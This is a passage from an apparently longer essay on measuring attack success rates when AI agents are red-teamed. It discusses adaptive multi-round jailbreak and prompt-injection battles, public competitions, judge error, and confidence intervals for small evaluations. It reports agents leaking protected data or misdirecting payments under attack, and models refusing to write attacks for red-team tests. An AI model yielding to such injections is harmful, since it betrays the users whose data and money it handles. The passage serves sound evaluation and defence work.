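If the chance of success in each scenario stays fixed and the attacker learns nothing between attempts, an average chance of 5 per cent per attempt gives at most a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The chance is lower if some scenarios are easier to attack than others.

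But attackers do learn. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the attacking model could read the defender's earlier replies and try something different, for up to 15 rounds. Three models played both roles, with five battles for each pairing in each scenario, or 945 in all. The authors calculated the success rate at several points in the same battles:

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
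| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

(The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a range of 8.3 to 19.0 per cent for 15 rounds. The figures in the table come from the later full paper.)

An evaluator who stopped after the first round would have concluded that two of these models were practically immune. The rates were still rising at round 15, a limit chosen because of computing costs, so the final figures depend on where testing stopped. They are also higher than repetition alone would explain. If every battle had kept the overall first-round success rate of 0.3 per cent, 15 independent rounds would have produced a success in about 5 per cent of battles. The actual figure was more than twice that. This comparison is rough because only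 three battles ended in the first round, but the role of learning was also tested directly on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their previous attempts won 13 of 36 battles, compared with none of 36 for attackers who had the same 15 attempts but couldn't see the earlier ones.

The attacker's ability also affects the results. Across all defenders, Opus won 17 per cent of its battles as an attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5 per cent. Some models are poor attackers because they refuse to attack. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) reports in *ADVERSA* that GPT-4 refused about 85 per cent of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests, so he trained a separate model to write them. Even that model refused three times in the final experiment, each time when asked to attack Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those refusals made Gemini look more resistant, although it had no attack to resist in those turns.

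A defender's memory can make attacks less likely to succeed. In another experiment for *Adaptive Adversaries*, attacks succeeded in 57 per cent of battles when the defender started afresh each round, and in 31 per cent when it remembered the earlier rounds. An agent that opens each email separately is more like the defender without memory, and a customer-service agent in a long conversation is more like the one with memory. The evaluator has to know which kind of agent the company plans to use.

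ADVERSA used defenders with memory, and its results showed almost the reverse of the pattern in the table. The attacker pursued five harmful objectives against three models in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. Four conversations ended in a jailbreak, three in the first round and one in the second. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that models may notice a persistent attacker and become firmer. Another explanation is that the attacker succeeded early in the easy cases, so only the difficult ones remained in later rounds. In the conversations without a jailbreak, replies did tend to become firmer, which slightly supports his suggestion. But he ran only one conversation for each pair of objective and model, and he rightly avoids general conclusions.

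In a public competition, the attempts also depend on one another because the same participant can make many of them. A participant who finds a working attack can reuse it with small changes, and the 2025 competition awarded prizes partly for the total number of successes. OpenAI's o3 was added to that competition late, after participants had practised on other models for several weeks, and the paper warns that this may have inflated its failure rate. The 1.8 million attempts are therefore equivalent to far fewer independent observations, though nobody has calculated how many.

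### Several rates with the same name

The 2025 competition also produced several figures that could be called an attack success rate. Successful attempts made up 3.4 per cent of all attempts. The paper defines its main rate as successful interactions divided by user sessions, and gives an average of 12.7 per cent. It also reports a rate of 100 per cent, because participants broke every model on every targeted behaviour. A chart of the individual models shows rates from 1.5 to 6.7 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Rates in that range can't average 12.7 per cent, so the chart and the average must count or weight sessions differently.

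Gray Swan AI hosted the follow-up competition and reported the results with partners at CAISI, UK AISI and several AI companies in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents may have become safer since the first competition, but comparing these rates with its 12.7 per cent can't show this, because the scenarios, participants and models were all different. The second competition also covered only attacks hidden in outside material such as emails and web pages, which in 2025 had succeeded far more often than direct requests (27.1 per cent against 5.7). The organisers have since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model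 Technical Report* (2026). A trend across these rounds would be meaningful only for scenarios and rules that stayed the same.

Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first is that the rates must estimate comparable quantities. They cite a paper that reported an 89 per cent success rate for its own jailbreak method and 31 per cent for a rival, but the new method had 392 chances on each request and the rival had one. With 392 independent chances, even a method that works on 1 per cent of attempts would succeed on 98 per cent of requests. The new method may still be better, but the comparison doesn't show it. In their own experiment, they sent 160 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. When they sampled 50 responses to each at a very high temperature, 83 per cent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. That is close to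 the 88 per cent that an earlier study reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, although the two studies used different judges.

To make the quantities comparable, an evaluator has to specify what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, what the attacker can do, and the details of the set-up. When Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model with several reasonable choices of text formatting, numerical precision and filtering, the success rate ranged from 71 to 85 per cent. Without the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), it was 47 per cent.

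An evaluation also needs a rule for scoring broken runs. In the *Adaptive Adversaries* project's open competition, attackers were originally recorded as winning 4,277 of 18,422 battles, or 23 per cent. In 838 of those wins, the defender's software had crashed or timed out. Without those battles, the rate was just under 20 per cent, and the gap between the best and worst defenders shrank from 45 percentage points to 27. A company may well care if its agent crashes when reading an invoice, but it should record this as a crash, not a fraudulent payment.

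The second condition Chouldechova and colleagues propose is that the measurements must be valid. The harmless requests about dating apps violate this condition, and the scorer can violate it too.

### What a small scoring error does to a low rate

Suppose the company runs an agent 1,000 times, and it really fails 20 times, or 2 per cent. A language model judges the transcripts. It misses 10 per cent of the failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe runs. That sounds like a fairly good judge, but these are the results:

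| | Flagged as failures | Passed as safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real failures | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| **Total** | **67** | **933** | **1,000** |

The company would report a failure rate of 6.7 per cent, more than three times the true one, and nearly three quarters of the flagged runs would be safe. The false alarms dominate because there are so many safe runs to raise them on. If *t* is the true rate, the expected observed rate is

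0.90 × *t* + 0.05 × (1 − *t*).

A perfectly safe agent would have an observed rate of 5 per cent. Improvements would also be harder to see. If the company halved the true rate from 2 to 1 per cent, the observed rate would fall only from 6.7 to about 5.9 per cent.

At higher failure rates, the two kinds of error partly cancel. With the same judge, we would expect the assistant's 14 failures in 30 runs to appear as 13.4 on average, and the multi-agent system's 5 as about 5.8, which narrows the gap from 9 to just under 8.

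An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula by subtracting 0.05 from the observed rate and dividing by 0.85. For an observed rate of 6.7 per cent, this gives the true rate of 2 per cent. But when failures are rare, a small error in the judge's false-alarm rate changes the result a lot. If the judge flags 6 per cent of safe runs instead of 5, the same observed rate implies a true rate of about 0.8 per cent. To measure a low failure rate this way, we have to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, and few studies measure it that well.

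Repeated attempts make this worse because, as Beyer and colleagues note, each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If a judge independently flags 5 per cent of safe responses, 20 attempts against a perfectly safe agent have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one apparent success, by the same calculation as before. Beyer and colleagues recommend reading the apparent successes by hand, particularly in studies that allow many attempts.

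### When the judge treats systems differently

A judge can make one system look safer than another even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both truly fail 50 per cent of the time and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the responses from each, but the first appears to fail 60 per cent of the time and the second 46 per cent. This happens if, for example, the judge tends to flag safe responses from the first system and miss failures by the second.

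Differences of this size occur in practice. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million responses and found that their verdicts differed by up to 25 per cent for particular attacks and up to 24 per cent for particular models. The choice of judge could therefore decide which model looked safer, although the comparison doesn't show which judge was right.

Fixed scoring rules are more consistent than a language model, but the choice of rule can change which model looks safer. The main results of *Adaptive Adversaries* use rules that check particular parts of the defender's output, and these count 108 successful attacks. A broader rule, which searches the whole output for protected text even inside a refusal, counts 152. Opus failed less often than GPT-5.4 under the first set of rules (7.9 against 9.5 per cent) but more often under the broader one (15.2 against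 10.8). Some of the extra cases were refusals that repeated text the attacker had already supplied, which matches the broader rule but reveals nothing new. Others were real disclosures that the narrower rules had missed, for instance because a filter meant to ignore refusals was triggered by a word in the email address the defender was supposed to protect. I wouldn't trust either ordering without reading the cases where the rules disagree.

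Using several judges can help, if the evaluator looks at what they disagree about. ADVERSA used three language models to score every reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and counted a reply as a jailbreak when at least two of them gave it a 4 or a 5. A later version of the paper, by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, reports that pairs of judges gave identical scores only 41 to 60 per cent of the time, and concludes that judges are unreliable in adversarial tests. These figures are less worrying than they look, because most of the disagreement was over whether a refusal was flat (1) or polite (2), which makes no difference to whether the attack succeeded. All three judges agreed on each of the four jailbreaks.

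The judges' agreement doesn't prove that they were right, because they were also the three models under test and may share blind spots. The judges read only the current reply according to the first version of the paper, but the whole conversation according to the second. This difference could affect the scores, since a reply that looks harmless by itself may complete a harmful answer from earlier rounds.

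Human review can introduce bias if it covers only some of the verdicts. In the 2025 competition, automated judges made the first decision and human experts handled appeals. Participants had a reason to appeal when a judge rejected their attack, but not when it wrongly accepted one, so appeals probably corrected more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances.

Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples by hand for any new attack or defence. If failures are rare, it is better to sample the runs that the judge flagged separately from those it passed. In the example with 1,000 runs, this would mean reading all 67 flagged runs, which would remove the false alarms, and then a random sample of the 933 that the judge passed. A simple random sample of 100 runs would contain about two real failures, too few to show how often the judge misses them.

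The purchasing company has only 60 transcripts, so two people can read all of them without knowing each other's verdicts. For the payment scenarios, they can also check the accounts to see where the money went.

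## Putting an interval on one system's failure rate

The purchasing assistant failed 14 of its 30 runs. If the company repeated the test with the same model and scenarios, it might count 11 failures, or 17. An interval gives a range for the true failure rate, meaning the share of runs that would fail if the company kept repeating them indefinitely. For the assistant, a good method gives an interval of about 30 to 64 per cent. The most common method gives nearly the same answer here, but it becomes unreliable when a system fails rarely or never, as safer agents often will.

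### Confidence intervals and credible intervals

Suppose 100 companies test the same assistant, with 30 runs each. Their failure counts will vary, and so will their intervals. If they use a sound method for 95 per cent confidence intervals, about 95 of the 100 intervals will contain the true rate, but no company can tell whether its own does. The 95 per cent describes how the method performs over many studies. It is very often misread as the chance that a single interval contains the true rate.

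A Bayesian credible interval does allow that reading. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution showing how plausible each possible failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results to get a posterior distribution. A 95 per cent credible interval contains 95 per cent of the posterior probability. The drawback is that the interval depends on the prior, and two people may choose different priors.

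Statisticians judge both kinds of interval by their coverage, which is how often they contain the true failure rate. If a method's 95 per cent intervals have a coverage of 80 per cent, they miss the true rate four times as often as the reader expects.

### The usual formula and where it breaks

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If *p̂* is the observed failure rate and *n* the number of runs, the 95 per cent interval is

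*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*).

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the observed rate typically varies from study to study. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this interval for language model evaluations with many independent questions. For the assistant, *p̂* is 0.467 and the standard error is 0.091, so the interval runs from about 29 to 65 per cent.

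If a safer agent fails none of its 30 runs, the standard error is √(0 × 1/30) = 0, and the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if 30 runs had proved that the agent never fails. With one failure in 30, the interval runs from −3 to 10 per cent, and the lower end is still negative with two or three failures. The interval can also extend above 100 per cent. The assistant failed five of its six runs in scenario 2, for which the formula gives an interval of 54 to 113 per cent.

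Both problems arise because the formula uses the observed rate to estimate how much the results vary. An agent with a true failure rate of 5 per cent produces varying results, but if a study happens to record no failures, the formula gives an estimated variation of zero.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the formula's coverage is erratic even outside these visibly absurd cases. They warned that the common textbook rules for when the formula is safe to use "cannot be trusted".

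### How often the intervals contain the truth

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared the usual formula with other methods on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 in all. They then counted how many of each method's intervals contained the true rate.

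Even with 100 items, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell well short of their target coverage in small evaluations. Wilson intervals and credible intervals from a Beta-Bernoulli model stayed close to the target at every size.

Calculated exactly under the same assumptions, the usual formula's coverage is about 50 per cent with 3 items, 77 per cent with 10 and 87 per cent with 30. It is about 50 per cent with 3 items because, when true rates are spread evenly, half of all three-item evaluations end with either no successes or three, and the formula then gives an interval of zero width, which misses the true rate.

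The usual interval can be even less reliable for real agents. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) simulated tests of agents that operate phone apps, using true rates based on real results. In about 68 per cent of the real configurations the agents had always failed, and in most of the others they had always succeeded. With three runs per configuration, which the researchers describe as typical, the usual interval contained the true rate only 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent for the Wilson interval.

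The design of the simulation by Bowyer and colleagues favours the Bayesian method. They drew the true rates from a uniform distribution, which their credible intervals also assume, so these intervals should have the right coverage on average. They recognised this and repeated the simulation with other distributions. The credible intervals then tended to be too wide in small evaluations, which is less dangerous than being too narrow, and the problem shrank as the number of items grew.

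### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson published his method in 1927. It includes every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, and for each candidate rate *p* it uses the variation that *p* itself would produce. The interval contains all values of *p* for which

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. If *k* is the number of failures and *z* is 1.96, they are

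(*k* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± *z*/(*n* + *z*²) × √(*n* *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/4).

For the assistant, *k* is 14, *n* is 30 and *z*² is 3.84. The centre is (14 + 1.92)/(30 + 3.84) = 0.470. The second part is 1.96/33.84 × √(7.47 + 0.96) = 0.168, so the interval runs from 30 to 64 per cent. For the multi-agent system, which failed 5 of 30 runs, the centre is 0.205 and the second part is 0.131, so the interval runs from 7 to 34 per cent.

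The centre of the interval is the failure rate we would get by adding about two failures and two safe runs to the data. This moves the estimate slightly towards 50 per cent, which matters most when the sample is small or the rate is extreme. With no failures in 30 runs, the interval is 0 to 11 per cent.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals throughout because its groups of tasks are fairly small and many of its rates are close to zero.

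### The Beta posterior

For the Bayesian calculation, which is even simpler, the evaluator starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible. After *k* failures in *n* runs, the posterior is a Beta distribution (one of a family of curves between 0 and 1) whose two parameters are the number of failures plus one and the number of safe runs plus one. This is Beta(15, 17) for the assistant and Beta(6, 26) for the multi-agent system. A spreadsheet or statistics package can then find the points that cut off 2.5 per cent of the distribution at each end, which are the limits of the 95 per cent interval.

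The following table gives 95 per cent intervals from each method, including the Clopper–Pearson interval, for the two systems and for two safer agents:

| Method | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual formula | 29 to 65% | 3 to 30% | −3 to 10% | 0 to 0% |
| Wilson | 30 to 64% | 7 to 34% | 1 to 17% | 0 to 11% |
| Beta posterior | 30 to 64% | 7 to 34% | 1 to 17% | 0.1 to 11% |
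| Clopper–Pearson | 28 to 66% | 6 to 35% | 0.1 to 17% | 0 to 12% |

The choice of method hardly matters for the assistant. It matters more for the multi-agent system, where the usual formula puts both ends of the interval about four percentage points too low. It matters much more for the safer agents.

The posterior also gives the probability that the true rate is above a given value, which a confidence interval does not. With the even prior, there is a 36 per cent probability that the assistant's true rate is above 50 per cent. The ranges for the two systems overlap slightly, but this doesn't show whether the systems differ, because a comparison needs an interval for the difference itself.

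All the sensible intervals are wide, and halving their width takes about four times as many runs. To estimate the assistant's rate to within five percentage points either way, the company would need about 380 runs.

### Why the exact interval is too wide

The Clopper–Pearson interval, introduced in 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its upper end is the true failure rate at which 14 or fewer failures would have a 2.5 per cent probability, and its lower end is the rate at which 14 or more would have that probability. This guarantees at least 95 per cent coverage whatever the true rate is.

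The guarantee makes the interval wider. Failures come in whole numbers, so the chance that the interval misses the true rate moves in jumps and usually cannot equal 5 per cent. To avoid ever exceeding 5 per cent, the method has to stay below it most of the time, which is why Bowyer and colleagues call the interval overly conservative. They also note that it closely resembles the credible interval with the even prior removed. Its lower end comes from Beta(14, 17), which lacks the extra failure that the prior adds, and its upper end comes from Beta(15, 16), which lacks the extra safe run. Leaving these out moves both ends outwards.

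Kaur, on the other hand, recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval for reporting red-team results. The two recommendations suit different purposes. For a typical failure rate, an interval that is right 95 per cent of the time on average is more informative than a wider one. But somebody who approves an agent because its failure rate is below a limit may want a guarantee that the interval is right at least 95 per cent of the time, and the extra width is small. For the assistant, the interval is 38 percentage points wide instead of 34.

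The exact method is also better for an upper bound after zero failures. The one-sided Wilson formula gives a bound of 8.3 per cent after 30 runs with no failures. This is slightly too low for 95 per cent confidence, because an agent with a true failure rate of 9 per cent would complete 30 runs without a failure 5.9 per cent of the time.

### Zero failures and the rule of three

After a clean test, the useful question is how high the true failure rate could still be. If the rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

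(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after no failures in 30 runs is about 3/30, or 10 per cent; the exact figure is 9.5 per cent. The rule is less accurate for very small samples. Neither purchasing system failed any of its six runs in scenario 5, so the rule gives each an upper bound of 50 per cent, while the exact figure is 39 per cent. Six runs without a failure therefore do not rule out a failure rate of one in three.

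The rule comes from medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in a 1983 article, though doctors had discussed it by 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero or had not yet had a disaster themselves.

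The same equation, used in reverse, gives the probability that a test will miss a real problem. If an agent's true failure rate is 5 per cent, the probability that it completes 30 runs without a failure is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent.

| True failure rate | No failures in 6 runs | In 30 runs | In 100 runs | In 300 runs | Runs needed to cut the chance below 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
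| 10% | 53% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 5% | 74% | 21% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 59 |
| 1% | 94% | 74% | 37% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 2,995 |

Thirty runs are therefore enough to catch a failure that happens one time in ten, but will usually miss one that happens one time in a hundred. Larger tests can likewise miss rarer failures. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 0.1 per cent would have a 59 per cent chance of producing no harmful outputs on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts.

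The bound applies to all failures that happen, but the evaluator can count only those that somebody detects. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a judge flags none of the 30 runs but catches only 90 per cent of real failures, the bound on the true rate rises from 9.5 to 10.6 per cent. If the judge catches only half of real failures, the bound rises to 19 per cent.

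A published failure rate of 0 per cent may not mean zero failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results reported by AI developers and noted that "0%" does not identify an exact count unless the developer also gives the number of attempts or the rounding rule. For example, two failures in 500 runs are 0.4 per cent, which rounds to zero. The upper bound for two failures is about 1.25 per cent, roughly double the 0.6 per cent for zero failures.

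### What a clean result should change

An upper bound of 10 per cent is near the top of the plausible range for the agent's failure rate, and is not an estimate of the rate itself. Suppose a manager expects 1,000 attacks a year and uses the bound to budget for 100 successful ones. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean after 30 clean runs is 1/32, or about 3 per cent, which would mean 31 successful attacks. She might reject the agent in favour of a clerk who falls for 6 per cent of such attacks, although the agent is probably safer. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn against using upper bounds in this way and argue that it is better to be "candid than conservative", by putting everything known about the problem into the prior.

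The choice of prior matters more when there are no failures. After 30 clean runs, the even prior gives a one-sided upper bound of about 9 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that assumes little, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100 per cent and gives a bound of about 6 per cent. Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys and Wilson intervals for small samples. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the even prior and are wary of priors that assume more, because evaluators rarely have reliable information to base them on.

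A company making its own decision has good reason to use information from outside the evaluation. If an earlier version of the agent failed 3 of 30 similar runs, it would be odd to treat failure rates of 5 per cent and 90 per cent as equally plausible. But a seller could choose a prior that makes its agent look safer. A published result should therefore give the counts and an interval that doesn't depend on the seller's opinion, so that readers can add their own information.

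Kaur assesses the strength of a clean result by comparing how likely it is under two possible failure rates. Thirty runs without a failure are about five times as likely if the true rate is 5 per cent as if it is 10 per cent, which is decent evidence for the lower rate. They are only 1.16 times as likely at 0.5 per cent as at 1 per cent, which should hardly change anyone's mind about which of those rates is right.

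The paper also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is correct for 520 prompts when the candidate rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, but both results then favour the lower rate. A model with a 1 per cent failure rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so observing only one is also evidence for the lower rate, though weaker than observing none. If the candidate rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, a single failure favours the higher rate and is stronger evidence than a clean result.

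### The assumption of one common failure rate

Every interval in this section assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of failure. The purchasing data don't seem to fit that assumption. If the assistant had failed at a common rate of 47 per cent, it would have had about a 1 per cent chance of failing all six runs of scenario 1, and about a 2 per cent chance of failing none in scenario 5.

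Runs can also affect one another, as they did in UK AISI's July exercise and as they do whenever an attacker learns from each attempt. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has completed only one trial, and that a second requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over.

Before calculating an interval, an evaluator has to decide what *n* counts. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates an exact interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers therefore can't calculate an interval for the rate of harmful responses, which is the rate users encounter.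 Using 1,640 as *n* would also require an adjustment because, as Miller points out, several answers to the same question are not independent draws.

The purchasing company has the same problem because it ran each scenario six times. Its interval of 30 to 64 per cent is too narrow for untested scenarios, because the formula treats the 30 runs as independent even though they come from only five scenarios.

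## Why more runs do not replace more scenarios

The company could narrow its interval by running each of its five scenarios 60 times instead of six. It would then know very precisely how often the assistant fails on those five scenarios, but hardly anything more about how it would do on a sixth. The failure rate depends heavily on which scenarios the evaluators wrote, and repeating the same ones can't change that. In the existing data, the rate would be 8 in 24, or 33 per cent, without scenario 1, and 14 in 24, or 58 per cent, without scenario 5.

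### Two sources of uncertainty

An average failure rate is uncertain partly because the agent behaves differently from run to run, and partly because other scenarios would have produced different rates. Milletarì and Kundu separate these two sources of uncertainty using the law of total variance.

Suppose the company draws *M* scenarios at random from a large population and runs each *N* times. Scenario *i* has a true failure rate *ρᵢ*. These rates vary around the population average with variance *τ²*, the between-scenario variance.

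Within one scenario, the variance of the observed rate is the square of the usual standard error, or

*ρᵢ*(1 − *ρᵢ*)/*N*.

Averaging over *M* scenarios divides this by *M*. If E[*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)] is the average of *ρ*(1 − *ρ*) over the population, run-to-run variation contributes

E[*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)]/(*NM*)

to the variance of the overall rate. But even if the company knew every *ρᵢ* exactly, the average of its *M* scenarios would usually differ from the population average. Since the scenarios are independent draws, this contributes *τ²*/*M*. The total is

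Var = (*τ²* + E[*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)]/*N*)/*M*.

More runs increase *N*, which reduces only the second term in the brackets, while more scenarios increase *M*, which reduces the whole expression. If all scenarios had the same true rate, *τ²* would be zero, and it wouldn't matter how the company divided its runs among them.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the difference with simulated data. They gave 20 tasks success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and simulated 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was 48 per cent. Its standard error was 7.3 percentage points when they grouped the attempts by task, but 2.5 points when they treated all 400 attempts as independent. As they added attempts, up to 100 per task, the second standard error kept shrinking, although the simulation still had only 20 tasks.

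### The assistant's two standard errors

The assistant failed 100, 83, 33, 17 and 0 per cent of its runs in the five scenarios. To estimate *ρ*(1 − *ρ*) for each one, we multiply the observed rate by one minus itself, and then by 6/5 to correct for having only six runs. This gives 0, 0.17, 0.27, 0.17 and 0, with an average of 0.12. The standard error for these five scenarios is therefore

√(0.12/30) ≈ 0.063,

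or about 6 percentage points. This is slightly too low, because scenarios 1 and 5 add nothing to it, and six failures in six runs don't prove that the assistant always fails.

For a population of similar scenarios, we also need *τ²*. The variance of the five observed rates is 0.186, but some of that is run-to-run noise, which amounts to 0.12/6 = 0.02. Subtracting it gives a *τ²* of about 0.166. (Its square root is 0.41, so the true rates typically lie about 41 points from their average.) The standard error is now

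√((0.166 + 0.02)/5) ≈ 0.193,

or about 19 points. With unlimited runs the 0.02 would disappear, and the standard error would fall only to about 18 points.

The formula that pools all 30 runs gives a standard error of 9 points. That is too large for these five scenarios, because each is always run exactly six times, so the mix of scenarios can't vary by chance. It is less than half of what it should be for the wider population of scenarios.

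With only five scenarios, the standard error is itself poorly known. The usual remedy is a *t* interval, which here raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.78. The assistant's interval becomes 47 ± 54 per cent, or from −7 to 100, which excludes no possible rate. With unlimited runs it would still extend from −4 to 97 per cent. An interval that includes negative rates is crude, but a more refined method could not give a much more precise estimate from five scenarios whose rates range from 0 to 100 per cent.

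The next table shows what other designs would achieve if these variance estimates were correct:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error for similar scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 19.3 points |
| 5 | 60 | 300 | 18.3 points |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 14.4 points |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9.8 points |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 6.1 points |

To estimate the rate to within ten percentage points, the company would need about 110 scenarios with one run each, or 72 with six runs each. Even with unlimited runs per scenario, it would need 64 scenarios.

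For the multi-agent system, the same calculation gives a negative estimate of *τ²*, because the observed rates (17, 17, 33, 17 and 0 per cent) vary less than we would expect from run-to-run noise alone. A variance can't be negative, so most software reports zero. The *t* interval is 2 to 31 per cent, which looks much better than the assistant's. But five values are too few to measure a spread. Even for normally distributed data, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The multi-agent system may really be more consistent across scenarios, or the evaluators may not have written the scenario that defeats it.

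### What 30 runs are worth

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between scenarios:

ICC = *τ²*/(*τ²* + E[*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)]).

The share of the variance that lies between scenarios is also the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. When it is 0, two runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of two different scenarios. When it is 1, a scenario always has the same outcome, so a second run adds no information. For the assistant, it is 0.166/(0.166 + 0.12), or about 0.58.

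The design effect converts this into a loss of information:

1 + (*N* − 1) × ICC = 1 + 5 × 0.58 ≈ 3.9.

Dividing 30 by 3.9 gives about 8, so for estimating the failure rate across similar scenarios, the assistant's 30 runs give about as much information as one run of each of eight different scenarios. As *N* grows, the effective number of runs approaches a limit of *M*/ICC, which is 5/0.58, or between eight and nine. With six runs per scenario, the company is already close to that limit.

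An ICC of 0.58 isn't unusual. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the ICC on two sets of questions, mostly with 64 attempts at each question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, where agents have to reason and use tools, and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES, where they have to combine facts from several documents. These are large correlations, though neither test is adversarial and an agent under attack might have a different value. GPT-4o with web search had an ICC of 0.66 on the 86 questions of GAIA's middle level. By the design-effect formula, its 5,504 attempts at those questions give about as much information as 129 independent attempts.

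Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula for the standard error that wrongly treats all attempts as independent. For those 5,504 attempts, it would put GPT-4o's accuracy at 23 per cent, plus or minus about 1.1 points. The interval they report, 15.8 to 30.6 per cent, is nearly seven times as wide and matches the variation between questions. The published interval is therefore sound, but a reader who used the formula would get one that is much too narrow.

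The paper also recommends the ICC as a measure of how consistent an agent is, but its data suggest otherwise. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o was right 7 per cent of the time, with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 was right 44 per cent of the time, with an ICC of 0.63. The paper presents the higher ICC as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent, but its figures imply that the variance between attempts at the same question more than doubled, from about 0.04 to 0.09. GPT-4o was steadier because it nearly always failed. The ICC still rose because GPT-5 usually solves some questions and usually fails others, which increased the variance between questions even more. The ICC is useful for planning a study, but it depends on the mix of questions as well as on the agent.

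A pilot study can also overestimate the ICC. GPT-4o's estimated ICC on the hardest level fell steadily from 0.43 with two attempts at each question to 0.30 with 64. With few attempts, run-to-run noise makes the questions look more different than they are. Subtracting the noise, as in the calculation for the assistant, corrects for this on average.

### Dividing a budget between runs and scenarios

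Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed total number of runs, using more questions with fewer attempts at each is always better. Adding questions reduces the between-question part of the variance, while the run-to-run part stays the same because it depends on the total number of runs. In their example, where the between-question variance is assumed to be five times the run-to-run variance, 100 questions with four attempts each give a standard error 68 per cent lower than ten questions with 40 attempts each.

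This assumes that a new question costs nothing. That is roughly true for someone sampling from FRAMES, which has 824 questions ready to use, but the purchasing company has to build an environment for every new scenario. If each scenario costs £500 to build and each run costs £5, including review time, the assistant's part of the study cost £2,650. For another £2,650, the company could add 530 runs of its existing scenarios, which would reduce the standard error from 19.3 to 18.3 points, or build five more scenarios and run each six times, which would reduce it to 13.6 points.

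Minimising the variance for a given budget yields a simple rule. The best number of runs per scenario is

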